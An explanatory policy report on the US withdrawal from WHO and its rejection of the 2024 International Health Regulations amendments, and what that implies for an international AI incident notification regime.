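# The US withdrawal from WHO and rejection of the 2024 health regulations: what they imply for international AI emergency notification

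## The global outbreak alert system and the US decision to leave it

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Its member states founded it in 1948, and they meet each year as the World Health Assembly to adopt its rules and budget. WHO runs the system through which countries warn each other of dangerous outbreaks. On 22 January 2026 the United States, a founding member and WHO's largest funder, declared that it had left. Six months earlier it had rejected changes to the outbreak rules.

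The two decisions also matter for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have started to discuss warning each other of emergencies caused by AI, and most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States or China. An AI warning system would be of little use unless both countries joined it and stayed.

### How a country raises the alarm

A notification regime is an agreement that requires states to tell one another promptly about dangerous events, usually through a central body. For disease, the agreement is the International Health Regulations (IHR) and the central body is WHO. The IHR legally bind 196 countries, according to WHO's web overview *International Health Regulations*. These are WHO's members plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See, as the health policy organisation KFF explains in *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024). A state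 can therefore be a party to the IHR without belonging to WHO.

The health regulations date from 1951. The 1969 version covered six diseases (cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus) and relied on quarantine and similar controls. In 2005, after the SARS outbreak, member states rewrote the regulations to cover any health event that might cross borders, whether it arises naturally, by accident or on purpose.

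When doctors find a cluster of patients with a pneumonia that nobody can identify, their government must assess the event against criteria in an annex to the IHR. If the event may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The term means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The 24 hours start when the government has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the warning. The government sends the notice through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour. In the United States that office is in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). After the first notice, the government must keep sending WHO new information, including case numbers, deaths, laboratory results and the measures it has taken.

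The IHR also cover governments that stay silent. WHO can pick up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If it turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. Before 2024 the text used the weaker "may" instead of "should", as the marked-up version in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

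WHO warns other governments in confidence, and not always immediately. Without the reporting state's agreement, WHO generally may not share what that state told it until one of several conditions is met, such as WHO declaring an emergency or confirming that the disease is spreading internationally. The delay has drawbacks, but a state that reports an outbreak risks losing tourists and exports, and without some confidentiality it would have more reason to wait before reporting.

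WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after consulting the state concerned and a committee of outside experts. The committee for COVID-19 had 15 scientists, some from China and the United States. If the state disagrees, the matter still goes to the committee after 48 hours, so the state has no veto. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and cargo. These are non-binding under the IHR and lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

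WHO can only advise countries. The IHR give it no enforcement authority, according to *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, and an emergency declaration does not by itself close a border or quarantine anyone. In September 2025 WHO described itself as a secretariat "without authority to compel action by countries", in a statement that the Ugandan newspaper New Vision carried. One state can bring a formal dispute against another under Article 56, but none had done so as of June 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and there are no known reports of a first case since then.

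### The organisation, the regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The United States left one thing and refused two others, and different legal rules govern each.

| | What it is | How a state becomes bound | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO membership | A seat and a vote in the agency, with compulsory dues | By accepting WHO's constitution | Gave notice in January 2025 and declared its exit in January 2026 |
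| 2024 amendments to the IHR | Changes to the outbreak rules, in force since 19 September 2025 | Automatically, unless it rejects them before a deadline | Rejected them in July 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | A separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 | Only by ratifying it | Quit the negotiations in January 2025 |

The 2024 amendments (middle row) bind any state that does not opt out, while the Pandemic Agreement binds only states that opt in. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, draws the same contrast. The US government therefore had to formally reject the amendments, but could stay out of the Pandemic Agreement by doing nothing.

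According to WHO, the previous versions of the IHR still apply to states that rejected the 2024 amendments. The US government also treated the IHR as separate from WHO membership. In the joint statement that HHS released with the rejection, two secretaries said the amendments would have bound the country "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO". On that reading, the United States is still formally bound by the 2005 text's duty to notify within 24 hours. KFF was more cautious in 2024 and thought that leaving WHO might also affect US participation in the IHR.

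The amendments are modest compared with what some states had asked for. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name a national authority to coordinate the rules at home. They set up a committee of member states that helps with implementation but has no power to punish. They also give WHO the task of easing access to medicines and vaccines in an emergency. KFF expected the amendments to change US obligations very little.

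The Pandemic Agreement goes further into preparation and supply, including a still-disputed system under which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026), an October report from the openly partisan World Socialist Web Site, attributed the agreement's stall to the fight over pathogen sharing and drug patents. It also reported that the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cited that fight, along with "divisive ideologies", when the United States blocked a UN declaration on pandemics.

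### From entry in 1948 to exit in 2026

- 1948: President Truman signed a joint resolution of Congress that authorised him to take the country into WHO. The United States accepted WHO's constitution subject to that resolution.
- July 2007: The rewritten IHR took effect for the United States. The Bush administration had accepted them without a Senate vote, and with a reservation that left some of the work to the individual states.
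- 6 July 2020: During the COVID-19 pandemic the first Trump administration gave notice that it would leave WHO. The date appears in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (2025), the order that later revived the plan.
- 20 January 2021: President Biden retracted the notice on his first day in office, before it could take effect.
- January 2022: The United States proposed changes to the IHR, as did several other countries. COVID-19 had raised doubts about whether WHO could investigate an outbreak when the state concerned, in that case China, slowed the process.
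- 1 June 2024: The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus. The United States had been a vice-chair of the working group that negotiated them, and the State Department said that they kept "full respect for sovereignty of individual states".
- 20 January 2025: President Trump, back in office, signed Executive Order 14155. It revoked the 2021 retraction, paused funding, recalled US staff and ended US participation in talks on the Pandemic Agreement and the amendments.
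- 22 January 2025: The United States formally notified the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the notice that went out to other states, put the effective date one year later. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, so the notice relied on the 1948 resolution.
- 18 July 2025: The United States rejected the amendments, one day before the deadline. When they came into force that September, eleven of the 196 parties had rejected them.
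- 22 January 2026: The US government declared its withdrawal complete. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained the same day, in a statement on the website of HHS, that WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming money from the United States.

The US rejected the amendments less than fourteen months after the State Department praised them. The text was the same, but the US had a new president. KFF had warned in June 2024 that the coming election could change US relations with WHO in this way.

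President Trump's 2025 order cited WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic", its failure to adopt "urgently needed reforms" and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. It also objected to "unfairly onerous payments", saying that China, with 1.4 billion people, paid nearly 90 percent less than the United States. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), published on the day of exit, gave details of the first complaint. According to HHS, WHO had been slow to declare an emergency, had praised China's response despite evidence that China was underreporting, and had played down transmission by people without symptoms. An accompanying HHS fact sheet put recent annual US payments at about $111 million in compulsory dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions. The reasons for rejecting the amendments were different and concerned national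 sovereignty. South Centre called that rejection misguided.

### What an AI notification regime would do

An AI emergency is an event that an AI system causes or makes possible and that threatens serious harm in more than one country. An AI notification regime would oblige states to tell one another about such events promptly, again most likely through a central body. The IHR already cover some of these events. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen and released it, the state where people fell ill would have to notify WHO, because the duty applies whatever the outbreak's origin. But the IHR would not require anyone to report an AI system shutting down power grids in five countries.

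The steps could follow the health model fairly closely. A government would learn of an incident, assess it against agreed criteria and notify the central body within a fixed number of hours. The body would ask questions, warn other governments and perhaps recommend measures, such as cutting off access to a particular model. The two cases differ most at the first step. News of an outbreak usually starts with doctors and public laboratories, while news of an AI incident would often start inside a private company, and the government could not notify the central body until it found out. Lee and Hedlin point out in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws.

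No global, binding regime of this kind appears to exist as of late November 2026. The nearest equivalent is a planned channel for AI incidents between the United States and China, which each country announced after a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a work in progress that would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The plan has no central body and no provision for a third country to take part, and Lee and Hedlin expect that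 binding, verifiable agreements between the two governments will take a long time.

A wider system would have to overcome US opposition. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* in late November 2026. Anyone drafting a global AI regime would probably start from the IHR, which already have a notification deadline, a central body and nearly every state as a party. But the US government has just rejected the latest version of those rules and left the agency that runs them.

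## How a state leaves an organisation that has no exit clause

The US government regards its withdrawal from WHO as complete. WHO's member states have not accepted it, and in May 2026 they still treated the United States as a member behind on its dues. WHO's constitution has no general rules on leaving, so the dispute is about a condition that the US Congress wrote in 1948.

### A constitution without an exit

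The drafters of WHO's constitution left out a withdrawal clause on purpose. Steven Solomon, WHO's principal legal officer, said in January 2026 that they thought a "truly universal organization" would make the world safer (Jerving, 2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*). The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause either. The one exception WHO's drafters foresaw was that a member could leave if the others amended the constitution in a way it found unacceptable. Neither the United States nor Argentina, which gave notice of its departure in March 2025, relied on that exception.

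When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The legal scholar Giulia Bosi, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026), concluded from the drafting records of WHO's constitution that the drafters had meant to exclude a general right to withdraw. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took the same view in a report to member states on 20 January 2026. Argentina's government, however, reads the Convention as allowing a state to leave such a treaty after giving reasonable notice, according to Think Global Health (2026), a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations.

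WHO first faced attempted withdrawals in 1949 and 1950, when the Soviet Union and six of its allies announced that they were leaving. According to a 2020 article on the news site Devex, they were unhappy with the agency's work and with US influence over it. Brock Chisholm, WHO's first Director-General, replied that the constitution had no provision for withdrawal. WHO listed the seven states as inactive members, meaning that they had stopped taking part but it still considered them members. When they began to return in the mid-1950s, the Assembly asked for only a "token payment" for the missed years and did not make them join again.

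### The condition that Congress attached

Members of Congress noticed the missing clause before the United States joined. An early Senate draft would have let the country leave on 90 days' notice. In the final joint resolution, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that US financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly unanimously approved US acceptance of the constitution on those terms in 1948, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026). No other member has such a right, so Argentina has to rely on general treaty law to argue that it can leave.

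The US government gave the required notice in January 2025 to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of which states are bound by WHO's constitution. It then stopped paying, leaving its dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. The State Department told NPR that the US would make no payments before the exit (Michigan Public, 2026).

In his January 2026 report, Tedros put two questions to the member states:

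- Which fiscal year is "current": the year in which the United States gave notice (2025), the year in which the withdrawal was to take effect (2026), or some other period?
- Is payment a condition that the United States must meet before it can use its right to withdraw on one year's notice?

The question about payment matters more. If payment is a condition of withdrawal, the United States is still a member; otherwise, it left on 22 January 2026 and owes WHO money.

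Just Security argued that payment is a condition of withdrawal. Congress granted the right to leave and limited it in the same sentence with the words "provided, however", which would have little purpose if the United States could leave without paying. The analysis also quoted the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who told a hearing in July 1947 that withdrawal "includes an obligation to pay our assessments", so that the country would not "abruptly upset" WHO's finances. On this view, if the United States pays nothing, it has not met the condition, whichever year counts as "current".

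Bosi agreed that the withdrawal did not meet the 1948 terms, as did Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University law professor who directs a WHO-affiliated centre on health law. After the first Trump administration gave notice in 2020, a UN spokesman had already described full payment as one of the conditions the United States itself had set, and said the Secretary-General was checking with WHO, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan.

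US officials reject this reading. A State Department official disputed that the 1948 statute requires any payment before withdrawal, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2026). A department spokesperson added that "the American people have paid more than enough". A senior HHS official told ABC News (2026) that WHO's constitution does not oblige the United States to pay. These were short comments to journalists, and a detailed legal defence does not appear to have followed.

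The State Department's argument is the better of the two. Congress wrote that the dues "shall be met", but it did not say that a notice has no effect until the United States pays them. A tenant who gives proper notice and moves out owing rent has still moved out, though the landlord can claim the money afterwards. The senator's 1947 remark also fits this reading, because he described payment as a duty that comes with leaving and did not clearly make it a precondition. The HHS official's argument is weaker, since the payment clause comes from Congress's resolution and not from WHO's constitution.

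Unlike a tenant, who can usually leave even when rent is owed, the United States had no recognised right to leave WHO except the one in this resolution, which the Assembly accepted with the payment clause attached. This somewhat strengthens the case that payment was a condition of withdrawal, although Tedros's report left the point open.

Some governments treat the exit as complete. Israel's ambassador in Geneva said in February 2026 that it had taken effect on 22 January. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Constitution of the World Health Organisation* gives the same date for the end of US membership. But the Dutch entry was made in February 2025, almost a year earlier, so it probably copies the US notice and does not reflect a view on the unpaid dues.

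Whether the President could withdraw the country by himself is a separate question of US law. During the first Trump administration's attempt to leave, the Congressional Research Service (2020) concluded that the United States could end its obligations under international law with twelve months' notice, provided that the notice "later becomes effective". It found the President's authority under domestic law "less clear". Gostin argues that Congress took the country into WHO and that only Congress should take it out. He told Jerving that he had tried to sue, but that lawyers doubted that anyone would have standing, the legal right to bring the case.

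### How much the United States owes

Published figures for the debt range from $133 million to about $280 million, although nearly all cover the same two years, 2024 and 2025. The Associated Press (2026), citing WHO, reported more than $133 million. Just Security gave the same total, made up of just over $3 million left from 2023 and $65 million for each of the next two years. Two reports by the news site Health Policy Watch, Cullinan's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* (2026) and Fletcher's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (2026), gave $260.6 million, which is two annual bills of $130.3 million.

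The two figures for the US debt probably differ because WHO bills large members in two currencies. Since 2014, under the procedure in its *Assessed Contributions*, WHO has invoiced any member that owes $200,000 or more a year half in US dollars and half in Swiss francs. Half of $130.3 million is about $65 million, which matches the annual figure in Just Security's breakdown. The $133 million therefore appears to be the dollar half of the debt plus the remainder from 2023, while the $260.6 million also includes the francs.

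A rise in the franc against the dollar would also account for the highest figures. NPR reported $278 million in January 2026, and ABC News more than $270 million. WHO converts the franc half of its bills at the exchange rate on the day the Assembly approves the budget. If the dollar half and the 2023 remainder come to $133 million, a total of $278 million leaves about $145 million for the francs, roughly a tenth more than when WHO sent the bills. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but it fits them closely.

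If the United States is still a member, its unpaid dues will keep growing. Just Security put the 2026 dues at over $77 million. If that figure again covers only the half payable in dollars, the full bill for 2026 is about $154 million.

The sum that the United States would have to pay in order to leave depends on how the member states answer Tedros's question about the "current fiscal year":

| Reading of the 1948 condition | Approximate price of leaving |
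|---|---|
| Dues for 2025 only, the year of notice | $130 million |
| All dues up to the end of 2025, the minimum in Just Security's view | $260–280 million |
| Dues for 2026 only, the year of exit | $154 million, if the published figure is the dollar half |

The senator's 1947 remark supports the reading in the last row, because he spoke of paying for "whatever current year in which we withdraw". Nobody in the present dispute seems to have argued for that reading.

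### What WHO's members decided in 2026

WHO's staff left the decision to the member states. The Assembly had already postponed it once, in May 2025, when it passed the US and Argentine notices to WHO's Executive Board, the 34-member body that prepares the Assembly's work. The UN's legal counsel had asked for guidance on Argentina's notice. She wrote that WHO's constitution had no withdrawal provision, that there was no identical precedent, and that she could not determine whether to accept the notice, according to WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025). By contrast, the UN had told other states about the US notice within a day and given the date it would take effect.

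On the day the US left in January 2026, Rubio and Kennedy accused WHO of refusing to hand over the US flag from its Geneva headquarters. The flag came down that month, and the US mission said it was on its way back to the United States.

The Executive Board met in early February and took no position on the US exit. According to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026), Israel was the only board member to speak about it, and its ambassador saw "no valid reason to further discuss this matter". China, which was not on the board, said it was astonished that the others had stayed silent. Its representative said that members "cannot enter or exit at their will".

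The Board was more willing to act on Argentina's withdrawal. It adopted a draft by Argentina and Israel recommending that the Assembly acknowledge the exit, although Tedros's report had advised that the notice "should not be accepted as effective". Health Policy Watch reported that Australia and Switzerland wanted more legal clarity first. Think Global Health pointed out that the draft used "acknowledge" and not "approve", so the Assembly could have recognised the departure without endorsing its legality.

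On 21 May 2026, the World Health Assembly's Committee B, which handles financial and legal matters, agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 remains unpaid. It did so by consensus and without debate, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026). Article 7 of WHO's constitution lets the Assembly suspend the vote of a member that does not pay, and in practice it does so when the debt reaches two full years of dues. Nine developing countries, including Nigeria and Panama, were on the same suspension list.

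Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called the decision "consequential". The Assembly can suspend voting rights only for members, so in his reading WHO still counts the United States as a member until it pays. He is probably right about what the decision implies, but the United States was one entry on a routine list of debtors, and no state spoke about its case. The member states therefore treated the United States as a member without answering either of Tedros's questions.

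Argentina's case took a full day of negotiation on 22 May. Paraguay proposed that the Assembly formally recognise the exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave the matter ambiguous. Under the compromise reported by Sassmannshausen (2026) in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*, the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter, decided that no further action was desirable "at this stage" and said it would always welcome Argentina's cooperation.

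Gostin and Halabi (2026), two Georgetown professors, read this as a clear result. In their Washington Post opinion article, *The U.S. remains in the WHO. That's a good thing*, they wrote that Argentina remains a full member. That goes further than the text the Assembly adopted, which neither accepts nor rejects the withdrawal. Think Global Health had suggested that the Assembly make any acknowledgement conditional, for example on a binding promise that Argentina would keep reporting outbreaks. The compromise contained no such promise.

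There appears to have been no later decision on either country as of late November 2026. A standing notice on WHO's website describes the US withdrawal as "pending consideration by WHO's Governing Bodies". The Assembly next meets in May 2027, when the suspension of US voting rights is due to begin.

### What the exit conditions achieved

The conditions of 1948 kept the United States formally tied to WHO, at least in the view of WHO's members, but it still stopped taking part and paying. WHO cannot force it to pay. Losing its vote is a weak penalty for a government that has stopped attending, and Bosi doubted that it would persuade the United States to pay.

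WHO planned on the same assumption, and budgeted without the US contribution, 22 percent of all compulsory dues, "irrespective of the extent to which it may be payable" (WHO, 2025). It still claimed the money, but the loss led to deep cuts.

Members could in principle take the disagreement to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Article 75 of the constitution refers disputes there when neither negotiation nor the Assembly resolves them. No state is known to have done this over the US exit. A ruling could establish whether the United States is still a member, but it could not make the country take part in WHO again.

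The uncertainty complicates outbreak reporting. In early 2026 passengers on a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port fell ill with hantavirus, a dangerous infection that usually spreads from rodents. Think Global Health argued that Argentina's contested status made it unclear whether the government should notify WHO or its regional counterpart, the Pan American Health Organization, which Argentina had not left. Argentina's ambassador had told the Executive Board that his country would "continue to respect all the rules", so the doubt was more about where Argentina should send a warning than about whether it would send one.

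Bosi raised a similar problem in the US case, asking what would become of US participation in the IHR if the country really has left WHO. The US government treats WHO membership and IHR participation as separate. The question arises only if the exit is valid, because if the United States is still a member, its membership gives no reason to doubt that the 2005 rules bind it.

The same uncertainty makes it easier for the United States to come back. The Congressional Research Service warned in its 2020 report *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* that rejoining after an effective withdrawal might require new legislation or the consent of the Senate. If the withdrawal never took effect, the United States would not need to rejoin. A future president could send delegates back to Geneva, and the Assembly could restore the US vote once the country paid its back dues, probably without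 charging for all the years away, according to Gostin and Halabi. In an earlier interview, Gostin said he thought WHO would not insist on the old debts at all, because it needs the United States as a member. The Soviet precedent also suggests that returning would be cheap. The drafters of an exit clause for an AI agreement would have to weigh the benefit of an easy return against the uncertainty that comes with it.

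## How a state refuses amended rules

A state can refuse amendments to the health regulations by sending one letter, but it must do so before the deadline or the new rules bind it. The US letter of July 2025 rejected the 2024 amendments in a single sentence and gave no reason, and no government is known to have questioned whether the rejection was valid. Leaving WHO, by contrast, takes a year's notice and, in the US case, has ended in an argument about money.

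### When silence means consent

Article 21 of WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, which the Congressional Research Service gives as measures against the spread of disease, the naming of diseases, standards for diagnostic procedures, and standards for the safety, labelling and advertising of medicines and similar products. Under Article 22, such regulations come into force for every member after due notice, except those that reject them or enter a reservation by the deadline. Amendments to the IHR follow the same opt-out rule. The Assembly expressly recognised the right of states to refuse the 2024 amendments in the resolution that adopted them.

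The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement under its separate power to adopt conventions and agreements, where the opt-in rule applies. The agreement comes into force only after 60 states ratify it. The opt-out rule is much faster. The IHR amendments bound 182 states less than sixteen months after adoption, while the Pandemic Agreement was still not in force eighteen months after its adoption.

### The deadlines

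The period for refusing an amendment starts when WHO's Director-General formally notifies states of it, not when the Assembly votes. The 2024 amendments had two sets of deadlines because four states had refused an earlier amendment that changed the deadlines.

| Step | Most states | Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts the amendments | 1 June 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
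| WHO notifies states | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
| Last day to reject or enter a reservation | 19 July 2025 (10 months) | 19 March 2026 (18 months) |
| Amendments come into force, unless rejected | 19 September 2025 (12 months) | 19 September 2026 (24 months) |

A rejection has no effect if it arrives after the deadline. President Trump's January 2025 order took the United States out of the talks on the amendments but did not count as a rejection. WHO recorded the US letter as received on 17 July 2025. The two departments announced the rejection a day later and, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), which carried a Reuters report, said they had sent it on 18 July. Both dates were within the deadline.

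The shorter deadlines come from a package of changes that the United States proposed in January 2022. That May the Assembly could agree only on a technical part of it, which cut the time for refusing future amendments from 18 months to ten and the time before they take effect from 24 months to twelve. The United States accepted the cut, so it had eight months less to decide on the 2024 amendments.

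Slovakia refused the 2022 change because it wanted to keep the extra time. Its health minister wrote that some proposals then under negotiation would conflict with the "legal guarantees of its sovereignty". The Netherlands said it could not complete its constitutional procedure in time, and Iran gave no reason. New Zealand had just elected a new government, and its Ministry of Health said the refusal was meant to give that government time to consider the change.

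The IHR also give extra time to a state that accepts an amendment but cannot adapt its laws before the amendment takes effect. The state can send WHO a declaration listing the changes it still has to make, and then has up to twelve months after the amendment takes effect to make them. Tonga did this in 2007 for the rewritten IHR. But the amendment binds the state in the meantime, so the declaration does not help a government that needs its parliament's approval before it can accept an obligation.

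### Why eleven states refused

WHO published the letters from the eleven states that had rejected the 2024 amendments by 19 July 2025, and the letters differ considerably in tone.

| State | Letter received | Reason in the letter | Prospect of withdrawing the rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February 2025 | Parliamentary approval pending | Will withdraw if requirements are met |
| Israel | 4 July 2025 | "Continuation of the current circumstances" | Keeps the right to withdraw |
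| Canada | 8 July 2025 | Treaty procedure unfinished | Will inform WHO when it is complete |
| Czech Republic | 14 July 2025 | Constitutional requirements not met in time | "May" withdraw once they are met |
| Germany | 14 July 2025 | Legislation unfinished | Will withdraw once it is complete |
| Philippines | 15 July 2025 | Domestic legal requirements | Will withdraw once they are met |
| Austria | 17 July 2025 | Parliamentary approval pending | Will withdraw after approval |
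| United States | 17 July 2025 | None | Not mentioned |
| Argentina | 18 July 2025 | Legal, institutional and budgetary implications | Not mentioned |
| Italy | 18 July 2025 | None | Not mentioned |
| Brazil | 19 July 2025 | Approval by Congress needed | Will seek prompt approval |

Seven of the eleven states, among them Germany and Canada, rejected the amendments to allow time for domestic procedures. In these countries, parliament or another domestic body must first approve a new international obligation. Under the opt-out rule, a state that does not respond is taken to have accepted, so these governments had to reject the amendments to keep open the possibility of accepting them later with that approval. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to reject them. The Philippines welcomed the text and said that it was already taking steps to implement it, and Brazil had begun to prepare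 its agencies.

The refusals by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States look political. None cited an unfinished procedure, and only Israel raised the possibility of reconsidering. Israel's refusal is the hardest to classify because it did not explain what circumstances might change its position. The IHR do not require a state to give reasons for a rejection, and the US government gave its reasons, which concerned sovereignty, in a separate public statement.

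The shorter deadlines probably caused some of the procedural refusals. Germany withdrew its rejection with effect from 23 February 2026, about three weeks before the old 18-month deadline would have expired, so under that deadline it need not have rejected the amendments. Canada's handling of the 2022 change is further evidence. That change still had 24 months to take effect, and Government of Canada's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) shows that Canada formally accepted it on 24 May 2024, a week before it came into force. More time would not have helped every state, though. The Netherlands had the longer deadline and still sent its rejection more than a year early, because it did not expect to be ready by March 2026.

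### How many states refuse the amendments now

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the 2024 amendments in March 2026, as their later deadline approached. That brought the list to thirteen states, as Germany was no longer on it.

*Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 presentation on aviation and health by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, lists the same thirteen as states where an older version of the IHR applies. Canada appears to have withdrawn its rejection since then, which would leave twelve as of late November 2026. No other state seems to have changed its position.

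Of the eleven refusals in July 2025, seven were procedural and four were political. If Canada has left the list, five of the procedural refusals remain: Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the Philippines. All four political refusals are still in place.

The March 2026 refusals by Slovakia, Iran and New Zealand also look more political than procedural, although the evidence is thinner. Slovakia had raised sovereignty concerns in 2023. Iran gave no reason for refusing the 2022 change. New Zealand had asked for time in 2023, and its health ministry then planned a full review with Cabinet approval, a national interest analysis and an examination by Parliament. By March 2026 the country had been given the full 18 months, so a lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In *NZ's Rejection Of Amendments To WHO's International Health Regulations Ill-Advised*, the New Zealand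 College of Public Health Medicine called the decision contrary to the national interest.

A state can withdraw a rejection at any time, and the amendments then bind it as soon as WHO receives the notice. Under the IHR, however, a WHO member that accepted an amendment, or forgot to answer, cannot reject it after the deadline. A cautious government that is still undecided as the deadline approaches therefore has a reason to reject the amendments.

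### Refusing only a part

A state that objects to one clause can accept the rest and enter a reservation. This is harder than rejecting everything, because other states can object, and for an amendment they have three months to do so. If fewer than a third object, the reservation stands. Otherwise, WHO asks the state to withdraw it. If the state refuses, the Assembly can decide by majority vote that the reservation is incompatible with the purpose of the IHR, and the amendment then does not apply to that state until it drops the reservation.

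Other states can object to a reservation but not to a rejection, so a government with a single serious objection has some incentive to reject all the amendments. The Holy See took the harder route in July 2025 and accepted the 2024 amendments with two reservations.

The US reservation to the rewritten IHR allows the federal government merely to recommend that individual states carry out tasks that US law assigns to them. Iran objected that this gave US states "the option of exempting themselves from full compliance". The European Union declared that it understood the reservation to leave US obligations intact. Far fewer than a third of the parties objected, and the reservation still stands, whichever version of the IHR applies to the United States.

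### Three versions of the same rules

Because of the rejections, three versions of the IHR are now in force. The numbers below come from Shideed and Barragán Montes and predate Canada's apparent change.

| Version | States | Duty to report | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments | 184 | Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event; "should" also keep WHO informed of unclear events | Adds the pandemic emergency, a national authority, a funding mechanism and an implementation committee |
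| With the 2014 and 2022 amendments | 9, including the United States | The same 24 hours; "may" keep WHO informed of unclear events | Ten months to refuse future amendments |
| With the 2014 amendment only | 4 | The same 24 hours; "may" keep WHO informed of unclear events | 18 months to refuse future amendments |

The 2014 amendment dealt only with how long a yellow fever vaccination remains valid.

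The core duty to report is the same in all three versions. A state must notify WHO of an event if it judges that at least two of four criteria are met: the impact is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread abroad, or it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A state must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS.

Under the 2024 amendments, a state "should" discuss with WHO any event it cannot yet classify, which is slightly stronger than the previous rule. Having states under different versions of the IHR therefore does little harm to early warning, the part of the IHR that matters most for comparison with AI.

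Rejecting the amendments affects what happens after a warning more than the warning itself. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, that label has no legal standing in a state that rejected the amendments. The practical effect is small, because a pandemic emergency is by definition also a public health emergency of international concern, which all three versions of the regulations cover. Such a state has not accepted the new funding duties either, but these are heavily qualified. They require states to maintain or increase domestic funding only "as necessary", subject to their laws and available resources.

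It is less clear whether a state that rejected the 2024 text may sit on the new implementation committee. The text says the committee consists of "all States Parties", but such a state has not accepted the committee. When a state with the new version deals with a state with an older one, general treaty law applies the version that both have accepted. Germany and the United States, for example, deal with each other under the rules as they stood after the 2022 change.

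When the United States accepted the rewritten IHR, it attached its own interpretations of the duty to report. Under one, states must notify WHO of dangerous events whatever their origin, including the deliberate release of biological, chemical or radioactive material. Another concerned the duty to pass on, "as far as practicable", evidence of health risks in other countries. The United States said that it would not consider a notice practicable if giving it undermined US military operations. Iran objected to both interpretations.

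### Is the United States still bound by the earlier rules?

Shideed and Barragán Montes still list the United States among the nine states under the version of the IHR with the 2014 and 2022 amendments. Whether that is right depends on whether the country has left WHO and whether leaving also ends a state's participation in the IHR, both of which are disputed.

The Assembly treated the United States as a WHO member in May 2026. If it is still a member, the earlier IHR bind it like any other member. Just Security noted in January 2026 that the UN Secretary-General still listed it as a party to WHO's constitution. The question is harder if the US government is right that its exit took effect on 22 January 2026.

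Under Article 64, a state that is not a WHO member can join the IHR by notifying the Director-General that it accepts them, and it becomes a party three months after WHO receives the notice. The Observer State of Palestine, which is not a WHO member, became a party in December 2025, bringing the total to 197. As a new party it accepted the rules with all the amendments, so it now has slightly more duties under the IHR than the United States.

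Palestine's case shows that a state's acceptance can bind it to the IHR without WHO membership. The United States also accepted the rewritten IHR in writing, in the letter that contained its reservation. Nothing in the IHR ends a party's obligations when it leaves WHO. Under Article 64, a non-member can withdraw from the IHR at any time by sending a notice, which takes effect six months later. On this reading, the earlier IHR bind the United States until it sends such a notice.

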